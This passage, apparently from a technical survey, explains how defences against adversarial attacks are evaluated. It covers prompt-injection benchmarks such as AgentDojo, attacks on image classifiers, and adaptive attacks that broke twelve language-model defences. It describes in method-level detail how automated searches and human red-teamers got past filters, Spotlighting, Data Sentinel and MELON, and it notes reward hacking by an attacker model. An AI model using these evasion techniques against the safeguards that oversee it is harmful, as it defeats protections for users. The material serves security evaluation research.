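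The models also have opposite weaknesses, which the overall rates don't show. When the researchers repeated the password scenario with more contests, Opus leaked the password in 30 of 60, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In one contest, Opus refused to share the password, then used it as an example while explaining how to encode special characters. In the conference scenario, Gemini accepted forged review scores in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. A benchmark with only the password scenario would rank the three models very differently from one with only the conference scenario.

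Conley and Chang (2026) compared single prompts with longer conversations on a larger scale in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network and security company Cisco. They tested 15 closed models from five companies with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks spread over 1,456 conversations. In the conversations, the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona, or approach the goal gradually. The figures below are shares of individual prompts or attacks, not of conversations.

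| Model | Success with single prompts | Success in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Attacks on most of these models succeeded more often in conversations than with single prompts, but the reverse was true for Amazon's three Nova models. Attacks on Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest success rate of the 15 models with single prompts and the lowest in conversations. A company that looked only at single prompts would therefore choose Gemini 3 Pro over Nova 2 Lite, even though Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better in conversations.

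It's less clear how much of each change is due to the conversation itself. The single prompts and the conversations came from separate sets of attacks, so one set may have suited some models better. Cisco's team had also chosen prompts partly because they tended to work, and Conley and Chang didn't re-check the success labels. The models lacked the filters and instructions that a finished product would have. Cisco also has a commercial interest, since it sells security products for AI systems. Its announcement of the study argues that protection has to move outside the model, and mentions its product Cisco AI Defense. These problems don't show that the reversals are wrong, but the exact rates need independent confirmation before anyone uses them to choose a supplier.

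Both studies leave out delayed attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a user may give an agent several tasks without clearing its context, so a planted instruction could lie dormant until a later task provides the right tools. AgentDojo didn't cover this in 2024.

### How public scenarios age

A scenario becomes less informative once it is public. Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo's tasks, the correct tool calls and complete transcripts of their tests. Developers who collect text from the web to train a new model may pick up some of this material, intentionally or not. The model could then do well only because it recognises a task or attack. Conley and Chang cite a survey of 210 AI safety benchmarks that lists such contamination among their common faults. This is a reason to worry about any public benchmark, but it is not evidence that a particular model was trained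 on AgentDojo.

Benchmarks also become saturated when scores get so close to the limit that they no longer separate good defences from better ones. *Indirect Prompt Injections* found that a simple firewall between the agent and its tools saturated AgentDojo and three other public benchmarks. This could mean that firewalls solve the problem, or that the benchmarks had become too easy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect the benchmarks. Almost no attacks on AgentDojo reportedly succeed against several defences that restrict an agent's actions by fixed rules, but these defences were mostly tested against attacks that existed before they did.

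A defence can fit a benchmark closely without any leak. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 to none in the conference scenario, where the forged scores arrive as an addition of this kind, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario. If the benchmark had contained only forged additions, the paragraph would have appeared to stop every attack.

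### Keeping tests useful, and what that costs

The simplest remedy is to hold some scenarios back from developers. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which entrants developed their systems on 10 scenarios and the organisers scored them on another 21, which entrants hadn't seen and so couldn't adjust their defences to. The researchers have since released all 31, so later developers can adjust their defences to any of them.

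A tester can also set scenarios in a new field of work. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests agents that help run computer networks, where an attacker's text may arrive in support tickets, logs or operating manuals. Learning what a suspicious email looks like helps a defence less here. However, a worse score could mean either that the defence generalises badly or that the new scenarios are harder.

Keeping scenarios private permanently protects them from leaks for much longer, but outsiders then have to trust the tester's checks. The account number and the refusal words show how much can go wrong with those checks. Jain and colleagues could measure the effect of such errors because they had saved the defenders' replies from the main experiment. They hadn't saved the replies from an earlier run of 1,050 contests, so nobody can re-score it.

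The remaining option is to keep the scenarios and replace the attacks. *AutoDojo* searches for new attack text for each agent and defence, guided only by whether the last attempt succeeded. It raised attack success rates against many defences that had looked strong. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks and tasks, and planned new versions as the old tasks became too easy.

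When attacks are written fresh for each test, two laboratories testing the same defence send it different text, and the result depends on who or what writes the attacks. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as the attacker, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. On the same scenarios, a laboratory using GPT-5.4 would have reported about a third of the success rate of one using Opus.

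Saving the attacks makes part of the result repeatable. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of attacks, which worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two models. Replaying saved attacks is therefore a reasonable way to check an old result. However, a new model that resists them may have no better defences than the old one, since most of those attacks would probably have failed against it anyway.

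## What the testing of image classifiers taught

Researchers developed much of the method of adaptive attack by testing image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. The attacker's goal and limits for these programs fit into one formula, so researchers could repeat each other's tests exactly. When they did, they often found that a defence was much weaker than its designers had reported.

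### Robust accuracy

To a classifier, a picture $x$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The classifier $f$ turns them into a score for each class, and the highest score decides the label. The attacker adds a small change $\delta$, called a perturbation, to make the classifier miss the correct label $y$. A loss function $L$ measures how far the scores are from the correct answer, so the attacker looks for

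$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y).$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is the maximum size of the perturbation. Under the most common measure of size, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, testers usually set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, or 8 brightness levels, a change people barely notice. An $\ell_2$ limit instead applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

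*Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst perturbation within the limit. For large networks, nobody can compute the worst perturbation exactly, so testers search for it and report the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation they try.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard search is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack classifiers and to train them. Each step follows the rule

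$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD moves every number by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any number that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit.

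Suppose a picture has two pixels, $x = (0.50,\ 0.40)$, and a classifier answers "cat" when $10x_1 - 12x_2 + 0.3$ is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The result is 0.5, so the classifier correctly answers "cat". Let $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.02$.

1. The attacker wants the result to fall, so the gradient tells him to lower the first pixel and raise the second. He moves to (0.48, 0.42). The result is 0.06, still "cat".
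2. The same move again would give (0.46, 0.44), but both pixels are now 0.04 from where they started. The projection pulls them back to (0.47, 0.43). The result is −0.16, and the classifier answers "dog".

This formula is simple enough to check the search by hand. No permitted change can lower the result by more than 0.03 × (10 + 12) = 0.66, so a picture that started at 0.7 would be safe. This kind of check isn't possible for a neural network, whose loss has many peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. If PGD finds a harmful version of a picture, the picture is certainly vulnerable, but if it finds none, a better search might still find one. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

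Mądry and colleagues tried to find out how loose this bound is. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and the peaks it reached had very similar heights. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would find much higher ones. On that basis they proposed *adversarial training*, which runs the attack during training and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to do well on the attacked pictures:

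$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right].$$

Their CIFAR-10 model kept a modest 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. Three years later, a stronger set of attacks lowered the published model's accuracy only slightly, to 44%, while the accuracy of defences with far better reported results had fallen to nearly zero.

### When the defence spoils the search

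Most of those failures were caused by *gradient masking*, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the pictures that fool the classifier. PGD then fails to find those pictures, so the measured robust accuracy is too high.

The scale of a classifier's scores can be enough to cause masking. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 1,000, every picture keeps its label, so the true robust accuracy stays the same. But the probability of the top class now rounds to exactly one, and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) describe a published model with this problem. It labelled 81.3% of unattacked pictures correctly and 79.7% under a gradient attack with the usual loss, so it seemed almost immune, but its accuracy fell to 40.2%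 under their full set of attacks.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design leads to masking. It may contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. It may make random choices, so that a gradient computed for one choice misleads the attacker about the next. Or it may pass the picture through so many rounds of processing that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. They also list signs that a test has run into masking:

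- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so he should never do worse.
- Success stays below 100% even with unlimited perturbation, although the attacker could then swap the picture for a different one.
- A larger $\epsilon$ doesn't bring more success.
- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Random changes fool the classifier where PGD finds nothing.

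A defence can mask gradients without showing any of these signs, and designers have misread signs that were there. One defence combined many classifiers through error-correcting codes, and its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.5$. An attacker allowed changes that large can turn every picture the same plain grey, so no classifier can beat the 10% it would get by guessing. The designers cited the graph containing the 40% figure as evidence that their defence did not mask gradients. A chain of logarithms in their code had in fact masked them by making them numerically unstable.

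### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues tested the defences in the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model stated in each paper. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held.

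The team attacked these defences by recovering a usable gradient, not by looking for a new kind of weakness. When a defence included a step such as rounding, they ran that step normally to get the classifier's answer but replaced it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. When a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The designers of one random defence had called such an attack "computationally impossible", but it reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

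After this, designers began to attack their own defences adaptively. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues asked whether this had solved the problem. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all of them whatever the outcome. They got past all thirteen using only well-known techniques.

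The first two examples in the table come from Athalye and colleagues, and the other three from Tramèr and colleagues. The datasets and limits differ between rows, so the accuracies are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy on re-test | What the new attack changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding pixels as on/off switches, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Used a smooth stand-in for the switches |
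| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Averaged over many random resizings |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Averaged over 20,000 nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Removed the unstable logarithms |
| Mixing in random other pictures | About 57% | 43.9% | Included the mixing in the gradient |

Some of the failures took no insight to find. One ensemble (several models that vote) had a reported accuracy of 48.4% against ten steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per picture. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original, reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times reduced it to zero. Anyone who had stopped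 earlier would have published a figure that overstated the defence's robustness.

Another of the thirteen defences is closer to the filter in front of an email assistant, because it flags attacked pictures instead of trying to label them correctly. It relies on the theory that the classifier's scores for these pictures react abnormally to random noise. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then aimed for pictures whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, instead of pictures that were as wrong as possible, and the detector caught 17% of them. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, though it flagged some harmless pictures by mistake. The standard attacks had been easy to detect because they pushed the scores further than they needed to, and the detector was picking up that excess.

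Even careful designers can get the attacker's objective slightly wrong. One defence used a separate detector for each class. Its designers did attack it adaptively, but their attack tried to fool all the detectors, when an attacker only has to fool the one for the target class. With the attack corrected, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, at a false positive rate of 5%. Tramèr and colleagues think 11% is close to the truth, and they give reasons a reader can check. The defence is simple, and doubling the number of attack steps and restarting ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point.

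Adding a defence can also make a model weaker. Under attack, a model with adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy, while one that added the on/off encoding fell to 30% in the same setting. The encoding had badly weakened the attacks used in training, so the combined model never learned to resist strong ones.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Croce and Hein, writing a month later, started from the opposite worry. Designers who followed the published guidelines still got their own tests wrong, so a test that depends on the tester's skill can't be the only one. They built *AutoAttack*, which runs without any tuning and combines four attacks:

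- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, with the usual loss;
- the same search with a loss that doesn't change when someone rescales the scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradient.

A picture counts as robust only if none of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it. Using different attacks matters because any single one can fail badly. One model was 89.5% accurate under the first attack and 0% accurate under the second.

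Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. In the remaining case, its result was within 0.03 points of the result from a search that had used 180 restarts.

But AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on a defence's accuracy under attack. It left the defence that keeps only the strongest signals with 18.5% accuracy, while the tailored attack left it with 0.16%, though the two teams may not have tested identical versions. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. The two positions are compatible if testers use AutoAttack to reject bad defences quickly and tailored attacks to test the rest.

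*RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard of defended models that uses AutoAttack as its common test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 models by 2022 and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy anyone had found for it. Publishing the lowest accuracy is a sensible precaution, since the ranking can then be corrected when an attack tailored to a model lowers its accuracy further than AutoAttack did.

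The leaderboard has made visible both the progress in robustness and the accuracy that robust models lose on unattacked pictures. In Croce and Hein's tests, the best CIFAR-10 model kept 59.5% accuracy under attack but labelled only 89.7% of unattacked pictures correctly, while Athalye and colleagues' ordinary network reached 95%. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with undefended ones, finds that the newest robust models have narrowed this gap but that it is still substantial, especially on datasets with more classes.

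Defences also continue to fail. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review by a single researcher, reports that in 2025 a defence that uses an image generator to clean pictures failed once testers computed its gradients correctly. It also cites a comparison of 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the kind of attack. The models had learned to resist particular perturbations but remained vulnerable to others.

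### Proving robustness instead of testing it

A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within some limit can change the classifier's answer. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, so it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. For one classifier of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proven lower bound of 93.32% and an upper bound of 93.96% from AutoAttack.

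Exact proofs don't scale to large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get round this by building a new classifier out of an existing one. *Randomised smoothing* makes many copies of the picture, adds random Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to each, has the original network label them all, and returns the most frequent label. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that label under noise and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The answer then can't change for any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ size below

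$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "cat" and the other 10% as "dog". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The guarantee holds because a small perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies so slightly that most of it still overlaps the old one. Even for the network most affected by the shift, the share of copies classified as "cat" can't drop to one half until the shift reaches 0.64.

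A radius of 0.64 is small. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who spread it evenly could change each number by less than half a brightness level. Larger radii need stronger noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured the cost on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes:

| Radius | Correct and certified at that radius | Correct without an attack |
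|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

For comparison, the undefended ImageNet network that Athalye and colleagues used, which has a different design, got 78% right. Certifying is also slow. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds. Each certificate still had a chance of up to 0.1% of being wrong.

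The certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too. It also applies only to the stated kind of perturbation. Gaussian noise certifies an $\ell_2$ ball, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other noise distributions that certify other shapes. None of these certificates covers an attacker who shifts or redraws the picture. An attacker can also make the smoothed classifier decline to answer, which it does when the vote among noisy copies is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation inside the certified radius can cause this. As of May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still found no defence that combined proof, scalability and practical robustness to the attacks that matter for deployed systems.

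### What carries over to language models

The upper-bound argument applies to any system, including an email filter. So does the advice to include the whole defence in the attack, aim at exactly what counts as success, vary the kind of attack, and check whether more effort still brings more successes. Jain and colleagues' attackers were still making gains in their fifteenth round, so by this standard the test ended too early to show the defender's limit. The same cycle of confident claims and successful adaptive attacks has since repeated with language models.

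Human experts still routinely outdo the algorithms at attacking language models, so one of the warning signs is almost always present. A tester should therefore be suspicious of a low success rate for gradient attacks on a language model, even if the defence does nothing to mask gradients. AgentDojo gives the agent each harmful goal as an ordinary user request, which is a counterpart to the unlimited-perturbation check.

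The limit $\epsilon$ doesn't carry over to text. A change of 8 brightness levels leaves a cat looking like a cat, so everyone can agree that the label should stay the same. Even with pictures, the limit has to be chosen carefully. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke had a claimed accuracy of 75% on handwritten digits after an attacker had altered 55 pixels, though altering 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. Text has no comparable limit, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a complete rewrite can leave its meaning intact. The stranger who emails the office worker can also write whatever he likes, without starting from an existing message.

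Without an agreed limit, robust accuracy has no single definition for a language model, and a leaderboard like RobustBench would have no fixed set of permitted attacks from which to find the worst case. Certificates are also much less useful. A proof that a filter's verdict stays the same when any three words are replaced would offer little protection against an attacker who writes new text from scratch. Testers of language models have to limit the attacker through the other parts of the threat model instead.

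## Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

Designers of defences for language models usually test them by replaying a fixed list of old attacks, or by running a standard algorithm such as GCG with little compute and without adjusting it to the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences with methods chosen and tuned for each one. Designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues later presented the work at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference.

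### The attack as a loop

Suppose the stranger from the earlier example wants the office worker's assistant to send him a message, and can try out emails on a copy of the assistant. He *proposes* several versions of the email and *scores* each by how close the copy came to sending the message. He *selects* the best versions and *updates* whatever produces his next proposals, which may be a collection of past attempts, an attacker model's parameters, or his own idea of what works. Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of these four steps, and they used four forms of it.

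The gradient-based form is GCG, which needs white-box access. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defence and generally recommend the other three forms, which work on ordinary text.

In the evolutionary form, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) reads a sample of past attempts with their results and writes eight new ones. A second model, the critic, reads what the target did and scores each attempt from 1 to 10. These scores can guide the search even while every attempt is failing, when a plain record of success or failure would give no direction. The program groups attempts by length and by how different they are from each other, and keeps the best in each group so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early. This form can work with text-only access. However, most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 of their 800 permitted queries, and separate runs on the same case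 could end very differently.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker model's own parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. The model had 32 separate sessions on each case. In each session, it received the methods section of the defence's paper, then made five attempts in a row, seeing the target's reply and a score after each. The score depended partly on the probability that the target gave to the words the attacker wanted, so this attack needed access to those probabilities as well as the target's text.

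An attacker model trained in this way learns to do whatever raises its score. In one experiment, it learned that repeating a phrase many times tends to make the target repeat it too. This raised the score, but it exploits a general tendency of language models and doesn't show whether the defence works. Because of this problem, known as *reward hacking*, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

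The fourth form is a person writing attacks by hand. People can make progress with very little feedback, but they are slow and expensive, and some are much better at it than others.

### Defences that add words to the prompt

The simplest defences change what the model reads. *Spotlighting*, which the email contest also used, marks outside material. *Prompt Sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model still follows that request.

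Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Sandwiching on AgentDojo, and summarise the result as a rise in attack success from as low as 1% with static attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. Their detailed results are less uniform. The 1% is for Spotlighting on top of Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 28% of cases against Spotlighting and 21% against Sandwiching, compared with 30% against no defence, so the standard attack was enough to show that these defences did little for that model.

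Many of the successful attacks presented the action the attacker wanted as a necessary step in the user's task. Repeating the task doesn't help against this, because that action still appears necessary to complete it.

RPO, the third prompting defence, targets jailbreaks. Its designers used gradients to find text that, when added to the prompt, makes the model refuse a collection of known attacks. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

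### Defences that train the model on known attacks

A developer can also train the model on examples of attacks, hoping that it will learn to resist others. Meta SecAlign does this for indirect injection. Its designers reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the evolutionary search raised that rate to 96%.

The training did make the attacker work harder. The median successful search took 14 queries against Llama 3.3 70B and 37 against Meta SecAlign, a retrained version of that model. Someone writing emails by hand might notice the difference, but it would hardly delay an automated attack.

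*StruQ* trains a model to treat text between reserved markers as data, not as instructions. It tested whether an attacker who controls the data could make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. Nasr and colleagues used the same test, and their trained attacker succeeded in every case they tried, mostly by imitating the style of the system's own instructions. *Circuit Breakers*, which trains a model on harmful examples so that it stops before producing forbidden material, failed on 100% of the HarmBench requests.

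Image classifiers had failed in the same way when developers trained them on a fixed or weak set of attacks. Mądry and colleagues instead searched for new attacks throughout training.

### Filters in front of the model

Four of the twelve defences are separate programs that scan incoming text and flag attacks. Three of them, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small language models trained on both harmless text and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a commercial Google product whose design isn't public.

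The attacker's search now had to both get past the filter and make the agent act, so Nasr and colleagues included the filter's verdict and confidence score in the feedback. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded in 90% to 94% of cases against three of the filters and in 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also catch many real ones. The same trade-off appeared in the email contest.

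An outsider normally can't see a filter's confidence score, but he may be able to get it by running his own copy if the filter is public and he knows which one the company uses. So these results apply most directly to someone like the well-informed colleague in the earlier example, and the stranger with one email would do worse.

### Defences that rely on a secret

*Data Sentinel* checks a text by giving it to a second model, along with an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control of it, so Data Sentinel flags the text. Its designers tested it against some adaptive attacks as well as GCG, and reported that it missed almost none of them.

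Nasr and colleagues tried to make a model that was asked whether a message was positive or negative judge whether it was spam instead. Their attacker failed at first because the detector caught its simple attempts. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, and then it improved quickly. By the end it got past the detector every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The successful text redefined the task rather than telling the model to drop it, and the detector model could accept the new definition and still repeat the key.

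*MELON* runs the agent normally, then runs it again after replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call can't have come from the user's request, so MELON treats the outside material as containing an injection.

The search succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker model was not told about MELON, because it happened to find texts that had an effect only in the first run. Once told how MELON worked, the attacker model quickly began writing instructions that applied only under certain conditions, and the rate rose to 95%. MELON's designers could keep the wording of the replacement request secret and change it often, as Kerckhoffs's principle allows. This would probably not stop the attack, since an attacker can make the instruction depend on the user's real task and ignore the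 replacement.

### The same search with no defence

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defences on AgentDojo, and for these they also ran the search on undefended models. Seven of the eight appear below; Meta SecAlign is left out because it is itself a model and can't be added to another one.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Static ASR (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search ASR (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search ASR (GPT-5 mini) |
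|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

GPT-5 mini with no defence resisted the search about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, the most resistant defence in the table. In most rows, switching models helped more than adding the defence. PIGuard also cut the number of tasks the agent completed to little more than half.

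AgentDojo's standard static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 mini, with or without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly in a test on that model alone. *AutoDojo* found the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, on which the attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without a defence. Reports of a low success rate for a static attack on a defended model should therefore always include the rate for the undefended model.

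GPT-5 mini is also the main exception to the claim that nearly every defence broke. Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the search's success rate on it from 75% to just under 50%, which is still far from protection. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would bring a high success rate against this model too. That seems likely given how much results varied between runs, but they didn't test it.

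### The human competition

Over 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Each challenge paired a user task with a harmful goal. Participants wrote the text that the agent would come across, then watched its reasoning and tool calls. A program checked the outcome, and human judges corrected its errors on appeal.

Participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. They adapted their attacks to what they saw the agent do rather than to a description of the defence, so in this respect they had less information than the programs. They still produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON, and every challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

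On 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both people and the evolutionary search had attacked, at least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%. It's tempting to conclude that people are far better attackers, but the comparison favours them. The search got one run per case, and the people were a crowd. If ten people each have an independent 30% chance of success, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

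$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97.$$

A fairer comparison is between the search and individual people. Three participants attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75%, about two cases more than the search, which reached 69% without restarts. The other two did worse than the search. People did sometimes need fewer queries, with the best participant using as few as 50 while the search used up to 800.

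The success rates per submission look very different. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting on, compared with 28.8% with it off. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model easier to attack. The prizes rewarded short attacks, so anyone who had found a working text had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, each of which counted as another success. Against GPT-5, the rate was 0.0% both with and without Protect AI's filter. If participants did beat those challenges, as Nasr and colleagues report, they needed more than 2,000 submissions per success. For an owner who needs to know whether an attack exists, the count of beaten challenges is more useful than the rate per submission, which also depends on the participants' skill, persistence and incentives.

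### Why the results don't rank the defences

Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on the benchmark its designers had used, so a score of 100% on HarmBench and a score of 71% on AgentDojo measure different things. They also chose the attack they thought would work best against each defence. This is a sensible way to find out whether a defence can be broken, but it doesn't show which defence is better, and the researchers explicitly don't claim to compare them.

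The budgets were deliberately generous, and the AgentDojo tests covered 80 cases from three of its four suites. The search counted as successful if it achieved the attacker's goal, even if the user's task was left undone, which a real user might notice.

Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside material, because in most of the chosen scenarios an injection can't change such a plan and the attack would fail. They point out that fixing the plan in advance suits only some tasks and reduces utility. Still, the "twelve out of twelve" result applies only to defences that leave the decision to a model.

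### How much of the rise is due to adapting

An adaptive attack can beat a static one because it exploits something about the defence, or because it is a stronger attack that would have worked better against any target. The 100% success rate against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that the second reason accounts for much of the difference.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, using two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They assumed white-box access and used GCG and related algorithms to train a short string for each case, which they added to the attacker's instruction. The attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. With no defence and no added string, they had succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and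 only 9% on Llama.

They also tested two of the defences against strings trained on the undefended agent. One, perplexity filtering, flags text to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as the gibberish that GCG tends to produce. The other has a model paraphrase outside material before the agent reads it, which scrambles a carefully tuned string.

| Defence | Agent | Strings trained without the defence | Strings trained against it |
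|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filtering | Vicuna 7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filtering | Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna 7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 54% |

Both attacks here start from the same kind of algorithm, so most of the difference between them comes from taking the defence into account. For the perplexity filter, Zhan and colleagues switched to an algorithm that builds the string word by word and keeps it readable. For paraphrasing, they trained a second string to make the paraphraser leave the first one intact.

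Against filters that classify text, they trained each string both to make the agent act and to make the filter classify the text as harmless. One such filter, Protect AI's detector, which Nasr and colleagues later also defeated with a different method, had caught 61% of the original attacks. After the strings were trained, it caught 1% of the attacks aimed at Vicuna and 10% of those aimed at Llama.

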